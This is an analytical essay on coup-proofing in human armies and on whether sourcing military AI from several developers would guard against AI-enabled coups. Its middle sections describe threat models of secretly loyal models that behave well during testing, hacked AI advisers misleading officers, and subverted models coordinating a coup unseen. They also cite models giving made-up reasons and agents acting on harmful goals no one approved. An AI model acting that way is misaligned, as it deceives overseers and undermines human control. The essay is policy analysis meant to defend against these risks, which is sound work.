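Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst of Middle Eastern armies, thinks that politics explains only part of their weakness. In *Arabs at War* (2002) and later work, he describes similar failures in many Arab armies: junior officers who wait for orders, reports that leave out bad news, and units that can't adapt when a plan goes wrong. He attributes these mainly to habits taught by families and schools, such as deference to superiors. His best evidence is that the failures persisted after rulers eased political control. Egypt put more competent officers in charge after its defeat in 1967 and planned the 1973 canal crossing in minute detail, but its army faltered once the fighting departed from the plan.

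Fear of a ruler and deference to a superior would both make an officer hide bad news, so we can't tell from his behaviour in battle which is at work. It helps more to compare cases where only one of them varied. North and South Vietnamese soldiers had much culture in common, but their armies performed very differently. Iraqi culture cannot have changed much in the two years in which the Guard improved. Pollack has an answer to the Iraqi example, which is that the offensives of 1988 were carefully rehearsed and so required little improvisation.

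In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Biddle and Long found that education and skills, harmonious civil-military relations, and a Western cultural background were all associated with better performance in war. They measured civil-military relations with the recent-coup measure that Narang and Talmadge criticise, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters. Their result still does not support explaining performance by culture alone.

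### Fighting far from the capital

The loss of effectiveness may also depend on where the army fights. Armies generally grow weaker as they move away from their bases, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing changes how sharply government troops' effectiveness falls with distance from the capital. An average over many battles could therefore be misleading.

There are reasons to expect an effect in either direction. Powell (2017) observes that many leaders have stayed in power while parts of their countries remained in civil war, and considers whether coup-proofing helps explain this. It could if, for example, a ruler keeps his best troops near the capital to protect himself. In Mali in 2012, soldiers who doubted President Touré's commitment to fighting rebels in the north mutinied at an army base, and the mutiny turned into a coup. In South Vietnam, by contrast, distance from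 the capital helped the 1st Division, because the government had less to fear from it.

### Russia in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is a disputed case. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it had a National Guard that answered directly to the president, Chechen units loyal to their own leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, and the Wagner Group, a private force under Yevgeny Prigozhin. Russia opened the offensive on several fronts, apparently without one overall field commander. Prigozhin later accused the defence ministry of denying his men ammunition at Bakhmut, and in June 2023 his troops entered the army's headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow. These events resemble the coordination failures and resentment that scholars associate with counterbalancing.

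Much of Russia's poor performance has other explanations, though. The planners expected little resistance, kept the invasion secret from most of the troops, and sent in units that were short of infantry. Wagner grew during the war mainly because Russia needed men for assaults, and it recruited many of them from prisons, so it probably was not there to guard against the army. Wagner lost a great many men and fought badly by the ratio of deaths, but it captured Bakhmut in May 2023, while the regular army was gaining little ground elsewhere. Comparing the war before and after the state broke up Wagner as an independent force, following the mutiny, is unreliable because both sides' weapons and tactics were changing quickly at the same time.

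### Which measures do the damage

Using several AI models in one force would resemble counterbalancing, but it would not require promoting incompetent officers or stopping units from talking to each other. It therefore matters whether dividing a force does harm by itself.

The evidence of harm is strongest for choosing and removing officers for reasons other than merit. Narang and Talmadge found a large difference there, Talmadge's cases show how the harm happens, and Bausch's experiments show that the threat of a coup leads people to make such choices. McMahon disagrees, but relies mainly on evidence from one country. The evidence is next strongest for restrictions on training and communication. The case studies of these restrictions are persuasive, but the effective number doesn't measure them.

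The evidence on rival organisations is mixed. Pilster and Böhmelt found that counterbalancing was associated with worse losses, while Narang and Talmadge found that paramilitary forces had no significant effect on defeat. Both findings could be right. A small border police and a large palace guard both count as paramilitary forces, but only the guard would raise the effective number much. Rival forces could also raise casualties without changing who wins.

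None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of rival organisations from the effects of promoting officers for loyalty and blocking communication. Narang and Talmadge come closest, because they asked about different practices separately. Pilster and Böhmelt attribute their result to poor leadership, initiative and coordination. But a ruler who builds a second army often does other things that damage all three, and the effective number of organisations would rise along with those other practices.

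A cleaner test would compare armies with the same effective number, some that promoted on merit and let their units communicate freely and some that did not. It would also need to include united armies of both kinds.

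## The case for taking military AI from several developers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend something close to a mixed-model force in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), though they call their recommendations preliminary. They worry that if AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, a small group or even one person could use it to seize power, including in an established democracy.

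### Balance of production

Anyone plotting a coup today needs soldiers, who can refuse to take part. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, so Forethought proposes rules to replace it. Under the rule it calls "balance of production", a state would buy autonomous military systems from several providers, so that subverting any one provider's systems would not be enough for a coup.

The rule also requires the models that design and pilot weapons to come from several AI developers. Buying from several weapons companies would not be enough, because four companies might each build drones but rely on the same AI developer's models to design or fly them, and that developer could then subvert all four. An army would find the source of the models harder to check than the name on a contract, because it would need to know which models wrote the software inside each weapon.

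Forethought would combine this rule with others. Different officers would command different autonomous weapons, or several people would have to approve orders to large groups of them. Each weapon would have a remote off-switch that works whatever its model does. Models from rival developers could also monitor one another, but only if they are about equally capable. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging a country's AI development into a single project unless other risks make that necessary.

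The Pentagon also wants several suppliers, but for a different reason. During its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a senior official promised that the Pentagon would not depend on one company again, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

### Hidden loyalties, shared flaws and common advice

A secretly loyal model appears to serve the army while working for someone else. Forethought thinks that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. In this scenario, the executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey him and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until the army buys a model that has it. The army will test the model, but the model may behave well during tests, and the testers may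 have weaker AI than the company.

Forethought thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research. Resilience Media (2026) reports that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, has spent several years studying whether people can hide behaviour in a trained model and whether others can detect it. If the army takes its AI from several developers, a loyalty planted at one company affects only the part of the force that uses that company's models. To control the rest, the executive who planted it would have to win over his rivals or break into their systems.

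Hackers are a danger even if every developer is honest. If one developer's AI designs most of an army's systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout, and a few flaws would expose most of the force. Using several developers should force an attacker to find more flaws, but it helps less against a group so far ahead in hacking that it can find flaws in many different systems at once.

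Different models may also run on the same hardware. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, points out that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, so one flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable several developers' models at once. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required that at least two factories be able to make its critical electronic components, and prue suggests a similar rule for AI chips.

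The third danger comes from AI advisers and does not require autonomous weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser because it is the best of several. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters in Singh's *Seizing Power* hurried to the radio station to create this impression, whereas here they reach each officer through an adviser he already trusts. If officers relied on different advisers, some would receive a different account, and the doubt that defeats many coups would return. *AI Integrity*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that over 60 per cent of federal employees use AI daily, so dependence on AI advice is much closer than an AI-operated force.

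Having several suppliers does little against a ruler who openly demands that every military model obey him, since he can put the same demand in every contract. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the American executive branch has every reason to audit models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no reason to audit them for secret loyalty to the executive itself. To counter this danger, Forethought proposes dividing command and training models to follow the law.

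### What counterbalancing does to human coups

Counterbalancing is the closest human precedent. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin (2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies to find out why coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. A rival force could make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or it could give some soldiers a reason to resist. She found that resistance mattered more.

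Counterbalancing also provokes some coup attempts, because the army resents the rival force. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* summarises De Bruin's earlier paper on developing states, which found that this happens frequently. The extra attempts can nearly cancel out the lower success rate. In a hypothetical example, ten rulers without a rival force face ten attempts, half of which succeed, so five rulers fall. If rival forces raise attempts to fifteen but cut the success rate to 30 per cent, four or five still fall. Kyzym adds that the success of counterbalancing depends on timing, because the army may retaliate against a ruler who divides it.

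The provocation would probably be weaker in a mixed-model force. A model does not lose pay or rank when the army buys a competitor's product. Officers may resent getting a worse model than neighbouring units, and a company may resent losing part of a contract, but neither grievance is as dangerous as an army's resentment of a favoured guard.

Resistance is harder to reproduce with AI. Officers in a guard force fight army plotters partly because they would lose their posts if the coup succeeded. A model from another developer has no such stake unless someone trains it to behave as if it did. Splitting the contracts would therefore reproduce the separation between forces, but not the willingness to resist that De Bruin found more important.

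### The odds with one developer and with four

Suppose, for illustration, that any given developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of being subverted. A state whose force uses only one model then has a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole force.

Now suppose four developers each supply a quarter of the force, and each carries the same 5 per cent risk, independent of the others. The chance that all four models are sound is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, so there is an 18.5 per cent chance that at least one quarter of the force is subverted. The chance that exactly one quarter is subverted is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 17.1 per cent. The remaining 1.4 per cent is the chance of losing half the force or more.

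Mixing models replaces a rare total loss with a more frequent partial one, while the average share of the force that is subverted stays at 5 per cent. Mixing cuts the chance that a plotter subverts enough of the force from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent if half is needed, but raises it to 18.5 per cent if a quarter is enough.

These results assume that the risks of subversion are independent across the four models. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the models are either all sound or all subverted, and the state again has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. The table also gives a middle case, in which a common cause has a 2.5 per cent chance of subverting all four models, and separate causes bring each model's total risk up to 5 per cent.

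| Share of the force subverted | One developer | Four, independent | Four, half the risk shared | Four, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more | 5% | 18.5% | 12.1% | 5% |
| Half or more | 5% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5% |
| The whole force | 5% | 0.0006% | 2.5% | 5% |

Almost all the risk of losing the whole force comes from causes the developers share. If four developers failed independently, all four would fail at once about once in 160,000 times, so even a small shared weakness adds far more risk than chance does.

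The developers' risks may also differ. If the most careful developer has a 2 per cent risk and the other three have 10 per cent each, the chance of losing half the force or more is 3.3 per cent, even if they fail independently, compared with 2 per cent if the state buys everything from the careful developer. A state would therefore have to hold its other suppliers to nearly the same standard of security as its best one.

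### Separately written programs

Engineers faced the same question about independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best when the teams' mistakes are independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they are in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

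Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the number would have been about 127 if the programs had failed independently.

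In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They made 69 attempts with 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 test cases. On the next million, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different coding agents did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

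Many of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake is easy to make, so new authors often make it too.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The vote did little against the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

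Some shared mistakes may come from the specification, the document that tells programmers what the program must do. An ambiguity in the specification caused two other errors in the experiment. An army would probably give all its AI developers the same specification. If that document puts the head of state's orders above the law, four honest developers will all build models with that fault.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

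Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

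After adjusting for factors such as accuracy, being from the same company raised agreement between models by only about two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. This is a problem for an army that wants models that are both excellent and independent, because the best ones may be the most alike.

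Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that the developer made little difference. In a pool of 15 models, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that coming from different developers is weak evidence that models are independent, because developers train on much of the same public text, build on common base models or train on other models' outputs, and check their products against the same tests.

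Comparing the models' shared errors with random guessing exaggerates how unusual the models are, because some questions have one tempting wrong answer that people also choose. Forecasting allows a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

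Other evidence suggests that two developers' models can be largely independent. Over 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study, which used different tasks and possibly different versions. A pair that looks independent in one kind of work may therefore not be independent in another, so an army would have to measure the correlation on its own tasks, and again after each update.

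Accurate measurements of how often pairs of models fail together can still miss the most important danger, that every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them, more than twice the 2.3 per cent expected from the correlations between pairs. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. But Chen also proved that two groups of models can have identical correlations between pairs and still differ in how often all their models fail together.

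Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions, then formed groups of five from the models that differed most. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. An army could use such a measure to choose suppliers, but wrong answers fell by only about a tenth, which leaves the models far from independent.

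Majority votes are also an imperfect guide to how a mixed-model force would behave, because each unit acts on its own model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a vote cannot pick out a correct answer that only one model gives. In a coup, a loyal minority of units might still be able to raise the alarm or fight without winning a vote.

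### From shared mistakes to shared subversion

These experiments measured wrong answers on subjects such as geometry and law, and their relevance to subversion depends on its cause. They are least informative about loyalties that an executive plants. Rival executives want power for themselves and have no reason to plant loyalties to each other, so these cases may be close to independent. Shared inputs could still subvert several developers' models in the same way. A foreign intelligence service could plant material in public text that every developer uses for training, or one company might train its model on another's outputs, and the model could pick up a hidden tendency along with the skills.

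Hacking lies in between, because the correlation depends on how much software and hardware the models share. The experiments are most relevant to faulty training. If similar data and methods give models the same misconceptions, they may also give them the same harmful tendencies. Such tendencies can spread widely among one developer's models. Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The incident involved OpenAI's agents, so it shows the danger of using many similar agents, but not whether another company's agents would have refused.

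Testing could not settle in advance whether models from different developers would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, engineers cannot run enough trials to show that separately written programs do so. Subversion is even harder to measure, because a plotter would try to make the model behave well in every trial. An army would instead have to look for common causes of failure by asking which developers share data, chips, software or staff.

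### A few battalions may be enough

Even if the developers are independent, a plotter may need far less than a quarter of the force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In an army of 100 battalions, one developer's quarter would be 25. Four suppliers would then make it nearly four times as likely as with a single supplier that someone controls enough troops to attempt a coup.

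The reply is that those few battalions succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out. If the other three-quarters of a mixed-model force fought back, a subverted quarter would usually lose. If, under the invented figures, every subverted model attempts a coup and an attempt by half the force or more always succeeds, mixing lowers the overall risk below 5 per cent only if the loyal units defeat a single subverted quarter more than about 79 per cent of the time.

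Loyal AI systems can resist a coup only if they are willing to fight. A model trained only to refuse illegal orders would stay out of the coup, which is what the plotters want. To resist, it would need either an order, which a captured president could not give, or permission to act on its own judgement. That permission is dangerous, because the model could start fighting over a false alarm or because a plotter convinced it that loyal troops were the rebels. Forethought tentatively suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens but letting them act against AI systems inside its borders. Loyal units could then resist subverted ones, but the force might end up fighting itself.

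Units that use other models must also be able to fight the subverted ones. They need communications and intelligence that do not pass through the subverted model, and they must be close enough to arrive in time. If one developer supplied a quarter of the force, including every unit around the capital, that quarter could win while the rest was on the border, where coup-proofed states often keep much of their army. An off-switch might stop the subverted units without a battle, unless the plotters had disabled it first. Without a reliable switch, the state would have to station units with different models near one another, above all around the capital. In wartime, neighbouring units are also the ones that most need to work together.

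## The case that mixing models would weaken a force

Neighbouring units that run different models would have to fight side by side and also guard against each other, which might make them fight worse. The relevant comparison is with a force that uses only the best available model. Nobody appears to have made the full argument in print that giving units different developers' models would weaken an army, so the case is an inference from research on coup-proofing and on alliances whose members use different AI.

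Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, comes closest to making this case directly. She argues that a force loses speed when its units use AI in different ways, and imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence feed but have different default settings. One team fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a human to review the target. The mismatch delays the strike, leaves both teams watching the same ground, and wastes aircraft fuel. Both teams in this example could be running the same model. But models from different developers would probably have different defaults, so a mixed-model force would have this problem until someone found and removed the differences.

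### Allies with different AI

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) examined how forces with different AI fight together. He expects some members of an alliance to have good military AI and others to have little, which would make it hard to divide the work. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them, so a few allies had to conduct most of the campaign.

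Allies also hesitate to share the data that AI needs. Traditional intelligence sharing often means handing over a finished report, which hides where the information came from. AI systems may need large quantities of raw images and intercepted signals, which can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot do. The United States withheld intelligence from South Vietnam during the Vietnam War because it feared that communist sympathisers in Saigon's forces would pass it on.

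The third difficulty is time. Until 1978, NATO's analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. Soviet modernisation cut these estimates to 14 days for the preparation and four for the decision. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to shorten such periods further, and governments with different interests need longer to agree than one government does.

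Much of this would not apply within one country's army, because its units answer to the same government and have no foreign policies of their own. But the technical obstacles would remain, since the American armed forces already face them internally. Video from American reconnaissance aircraft is stored on several separate networks in different formats. The companies that build weapons and sensors treat much of the data as their property, so nobody can feed it into another system until they release it. AI developers competing for the same military contracts would have a similar reason to withhold data from one another.

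Later work on alliances also identifies the problem but gives less detail about its size. *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, argues that armed forces struggled to operate together even before the recent boom in machine learning, and that AI adds new difficulties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that technical problems could impede allied work on AI for logistics, but still thought the work feasible.

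### Misread messages and intentions

In a combined-arms attack, each unit needs to understand what the others report and predict what they will do next. Models from different developers may interpret the same report differently. According to Kreps, NATO officials at the Sigonella air station have acknowledged a version of this problem. Member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so two allies may reach different conclusions from the same data.

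Suppose an artillery unit fires at any target that a neighbouring unit reports with at least 90 per cent confidence. When they report 90 per cent confidence, one neighbour's model is right nine times in ten, while another's is overconfident and is right only seven times in ten. Of every 100 targets each neighbour reports at that level, the artillery will fire at 10 wrong ones for the first and 30 for the second. The army can correct for this by setting a higher threshold for the overconfident model, but it has to measure the difference first, and measure it again when the model or the battlefield changes.

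Units with different models may find each other's intentions harder to read than each other's reports. Two copies of one model with the same orders and the same picture of the battle will probably make similar plans, so each can predict the other fairly well even when the enemy has jammed their radios. Units with different models would have to ask or guess. This advantage of a single-model force is smaller when neighbouring units see different things, as they usually do. Copies of a subverted model could also use their similarity to coordinate a coup without sending messages that loyal officers might intercept.

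*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that using several models to coordinate military tasks could amplify risk and lead to cascading failures, in which one system's error causes errors in others. A force that used copies of a single model could suffer cascades too, and they might spread more easily, since a second copy would be likely to accept the first one's errors.

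Disagreement can expose a mistake. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical AI system that marks a convoy as hostile with 92 per cent confidence. The operators accept the recommendation, but at the last moment a separate intelligence cell recognises the vehicles as allied. That cell had other information, which is probably more valuable than having another model. A different model will still sometimes notice what the first one missed, but the shared errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured suggest it would do so less often than an army might hope.

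### Weaker models in some units

Unless the models are equally good, a force that mixes them has to give some units a worse one. The loss grows when units depend on each other, so averaging over units may understate it.

A hypothetical attack succeeds only if all four units involved do their part. If every unit uses the best model and has a 90 per cent chance of doing its part, the attack succeeds about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If the units use four different models, with chances of 90, 88, 85 and 80 per cent, the average unit is only about 4 percentage points worse, but the attack succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, a drop of about 12 points. Both calculations assume that the units fail independently. If copies of the best model tend to fail on the same occasions, the single-model force does even better in this kind of attack, because its failures are concentrated in fewer attacks.

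An enemy could make the loss worse by finding out which units have the weakest model and attacking them. The army's own commanders would send the units with the best model to the hardest fighting, just as the better-equipped allies did most of the work over Kosovo, and those units would wear out first. Commanders might also want to give them more troops and better weapons. That would make sense in battle, but it would concentrate power in the units that depend on one developer, which the mixture was supposed to prevent.

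How much mixing weakens a force depends on how far the best model is ahead of the others, which can change within months, and on whether the army can tell which model is best before a war begins. A model that does well in exercises may do badly against an enemy who has learned to deceive it. If every unit uses that model, the army will be in serious trouble, whereas a mixed force will have some units that the trick does not work on. Comparing a mixed force with one that uses the best available model leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong model.

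One model may also be better at reading images and another at planning supplies, so an army could become more effective by using each for the task it does best. But if every unit still depends on the same model for its decisions in combat, this arrangement protects less against a coup than giving each unit its own model.

### Testing and updating several models

An army does a lot of work between buying a model and relying on it in battle. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, describe this work for systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war. Integrators help specify the system, gather suitable data, test it rigorously, fit it into existing procedures and train its users. Afterwards the system needs maintenance, updates and a plan for shutting it down in an emergency. They compare this process to the development of the aircraft carrier. An aeroplane first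 took off from a stationary ship in 1910, but none landed on a moving ship until 1917, and the first pilot to do so died attempting the same landing five days later.

The people who use AI systems need preparation too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that armed forces train and qualify anyone who operates an AI system that supports command decisions. It also recommends that commanders certify frequently, or even continuously, that each unit can use its system to carry out their intentions. Neither work discusses mixing models, but a force with four models would probably have to do much of this training and certification four times.

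Testing how the models work together adds to the workload. If an army tests each new version of a model alone, with other copies of itself, and with every other model in the force, then *n* models that each receive *u* updates a year require *un*(*n* + 1) sets of tests. With four updates a year for each model, a single-model force needs 8 sets and a four-model force needs 80. An army might be able to afford 80 sets of automated tests in simulation, but field exercises with real vehicles would cost far more.

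Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that even an improvement to a model can change which mistakes it makes. They therefore want armed forces to control when they adopt an update and to be able to go back to the old version. But delaying an update in wartime also carries risks. Kreps describes how the developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, sent out improvements within days while units were fighting. If an army with one model learns how to recognise a new enemy decoy, a single update can give every unit that ability. With four models, four developers have to make the change, and the enemy can keep using the decoy against whichever part of the force is last to get it.

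Mixing models may also make it harder to learn from failures. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* notes that buying from several suppliers makes a country less dependent on any one of them but makes it less clear who is accountable. If units using two different models fail in an attack, each developer can blame the other's product, and the army will need detailed records from both to find out what happened.

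Mixing models also makes a force less dependent on any one of them. If a supplier withdraws its model or the army discovers a dangerous flaw in it, a force that uses only that model may have to stop using AI altogether, while a mixed-model force already has tested replacements and people who know how to run them.

### Contact that the government forbids

A government that mixes models to prevent a coup may also worry that the models will conspire. A subverted model might persuade others to join it, or send them a message that exploits a flaw in their software. The government could forbid direct contact between units with different models. It might allow only short messages in a fixed form, route them through a human headquarters, or keep each developer's data separate.

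This would recreate the problem of the two battalions whose request for artillery support took 2 hours and 40 minutes to arrive. If machines relayed the request and each of the eight handovers took two seconds, it would arrive in 16 seconds. But if an officer had to read every message that passed between models, and took five minutes over each, it would take more than five minutes. The state could approve some requests in advance. NATO considered a similar arrangement for missile defence, in which commanders would fire at incoming missiles without waiting for politicians to confer.

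Even 16 seconds could matter if the enemy's machines also act quickly. Faster relays also don't prevent misunderstanding. If two models interpret a map reference differently, the shells will land in the wrong place however fast the message travels. A slower human system gives someone time to call and check.

An American exercise that Lin-Greenberg describes shows how many links a fast attack can involve. A satellite or other space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically directed a reconnaissance platform to look more closely and pass what it found to a command system, which used AI to choose the best weapon and sent the target data to a nearby destroyer. If a different model ran each of these platforms, information would pass between models three times, with a chance of error each time, and a ban on direct contact between models would break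 the chain entirely.

The other three harms follow to some degree from using different models, but a government can choose whether to accept this one. It would be most tempted to do so when it most feared a coup, and human rulers who feared coups have often accepted considerable damage to their armies.

### Four practices and their counterparts

Talmadge traced the weakness of coup-proofed armies to interference with promotion, training, command and the handling of information. Some of these practices have close counterparts in a mixed-model force, though such a force would not automatically repeat any of them in full.

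Choosing a model for its obedience rather than its fighting ability is the counterpart of promoting officers for loyalty. A ruler can do this as easily with one model as with four. Mixing might even make a ruler less likely to do it, since one with several models can accept some doubt about the most capable, while one who depends on a single model has to be very sure of it. An army might also reject the most capable model because it would be the best at hiding disloyalty from testers, much as fearful rulers remove their most capable officers. Choosing a weak model would do more limited harm than promoting an incompetent officer, who fails to train his soldiers and whose promotion teaches his colleagues that skill is not rewarded. A weak model can fail to support neighbouring units in battle, but it does not make the models in those units worse.

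The counterpart to coup-proofing limits on training is a ban on joint exercises between models. Human rulers fear exercises mainly because tanks could move towards the capital, a risk that mostly disappears when models rehearse in simulation. A government might still object that models which learn to predict one another in exercises could also do so in a coup. But a ban would rule out the test Kreps recommends, which is to give several units identical inputs and compare their responses. The test is an inexpensive way to find the mismatches she warns about, which the army would otherwise discover in combat.

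A mixed-model force does not need duplicated command. One general can command four brigades that each run a different model, just as one general can command units with different makes of tank. Command would be duplicated if the government also gave each model's units a separate chain of command, which might happen under Forethought's proposal to divide autonomous weapons among different officers.

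Developers could also become a partial second source of authority. Wei and Shu warn that a supplier can build limits on use into its model, so that a company influences what an army can do without holding any formal command. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such limits, especially on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A commander can plan around these limits if the whole force uses one model, but with several models, one brigade might carry out an order that its neighbour refuses in the middle of a joint attack. In a coup, however, one model's refusal might protect the state, and it would be hard to keep that protection if every model had the same limits.

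The last practice concerns information. A model has no career to protect, so it has less reason than a frightened officer to hide bad news, but it can still mislead its commanders. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave made-up reasons for their recommendations, and these tended to match what users expected rather than how the model had reached its answer. Headquarters might then receive reassuring reports, much as Saddam did. This could happen with one model or several, although comparing reports from two developers' models might sometimes expose it. Mixing models adds a commercial reason to withhold information, because companies may not want their data to improve a competitor's model.

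### Difference without distrust

Coup-proofing a human army does much of its damage by making units distrust each other and stop communicating. South Vietnam's paratroops, marines and rangers struggled to act together because the country's presidents kept them apart, not because they were different kinds of soldier. Different models can still share every map, order and report, which is the main reason to expect a mixed-model force to lose less effectiveness than a coup-proofed army.

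Alliances offer some support for separating the two. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan included troops from more than three dozen countries. At first, their computer networks generally could not communicate, and they had no common picture of the battlefield for tasks such as coordinating artillery. NATO then drew up agreements on sharing intelligence and built a common system, the Afghan Mission Network, which worked well enough to become the basis for a wider one. The armies remained different, but they exchanged far more information. Lin-Greenberg cautions that connecting computers is much easier than making AI systems work together. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI tools could themselves help deal with gaps in data transfer between forces that were not built to work together.

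However, sharing everything may weaken the protection against a coup. Lin-Greenberg warns that one ally's false data can affect an entire alliance, and that enemies will look for the ally with the poorest security. In a mixed-model force, a plotter could use the least secure developer's units to send all the others false reports that loyal troops had rebelled. If the other models accepted those reports, the plotter would not have to subvert those models.

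How much mixing models would weaken a force depends on whether a subverted model can win over others by communicating with them. If it cannot, open contact helps the state, because a loyal model can report any attempt to recruit it. The state can then use different models and still have good communication, and the only drawbacks are the misunderstandings, the weaker units and the extra testing. If messages can spread subversion, the state has to restrict contact and accept much of the damage that coup-proofing does to human armies.

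Some distrust may be unavoidable in either case, because models that are meant to resist a coup must treat a neighbour's betrayal as possible. If a neighbouring brigade suddenly turns towards the capital during a battle, it may be part of a coup, or its model may have detected an enemy breakthrough and chosen a manoeuvre that another developer's model would not expect. A model that is too trusting will let the coup pass, and one that is too suspicious may fire on its own side. The more the two models differ, the harder it is to tell a coup from a legitimate manoeuvre.

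## Do teams of different AI models coordinate worse?

Nobody appears to have tested different developers' models in command of neighbouring military units, but researchers have had teams of different language models play games, solve puzzles and repair software. These mixed teams usually did worse than teams of copies of one model when success depended on acting together. They often did better when the task was to combine several answers into one, or when one model planned and another carried out the plan.

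### A survival game with joint tasks

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a survival game called ALEM. Three agents, a warrior, a forager and a miner, explore nine levels, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Each agent sees only part of the world, and they coordinate by sending messages. On the hardest setting, an agent that tries another role's job succeeds only one time in ten. Some tasks require two or three agents to stand around a target and act on it in the same turn, and an agent that gets in the way can be hit by a teammate. Other tasks require one agent to start the work and another to finish it within a few turns.

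A team's coordination score is the percentage of the available reward for joint tasks that it earns. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5 on the hardest setting, the best result among 13 models. Three of the researchers scored 18.9 in their only session at that level. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second on individual tasks but scored only 4.2 on coordination. An army that tested models only individually could choose one that works badly in a team.

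Six mixed teams also played the hardest setting. Tessera and colleagues compared each team's score with the average score its three models got when each played with two copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 points. Five scored higher on individual tasks, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. When both kinds of task were counted, the mixed teams scored only 0.8 points lower.

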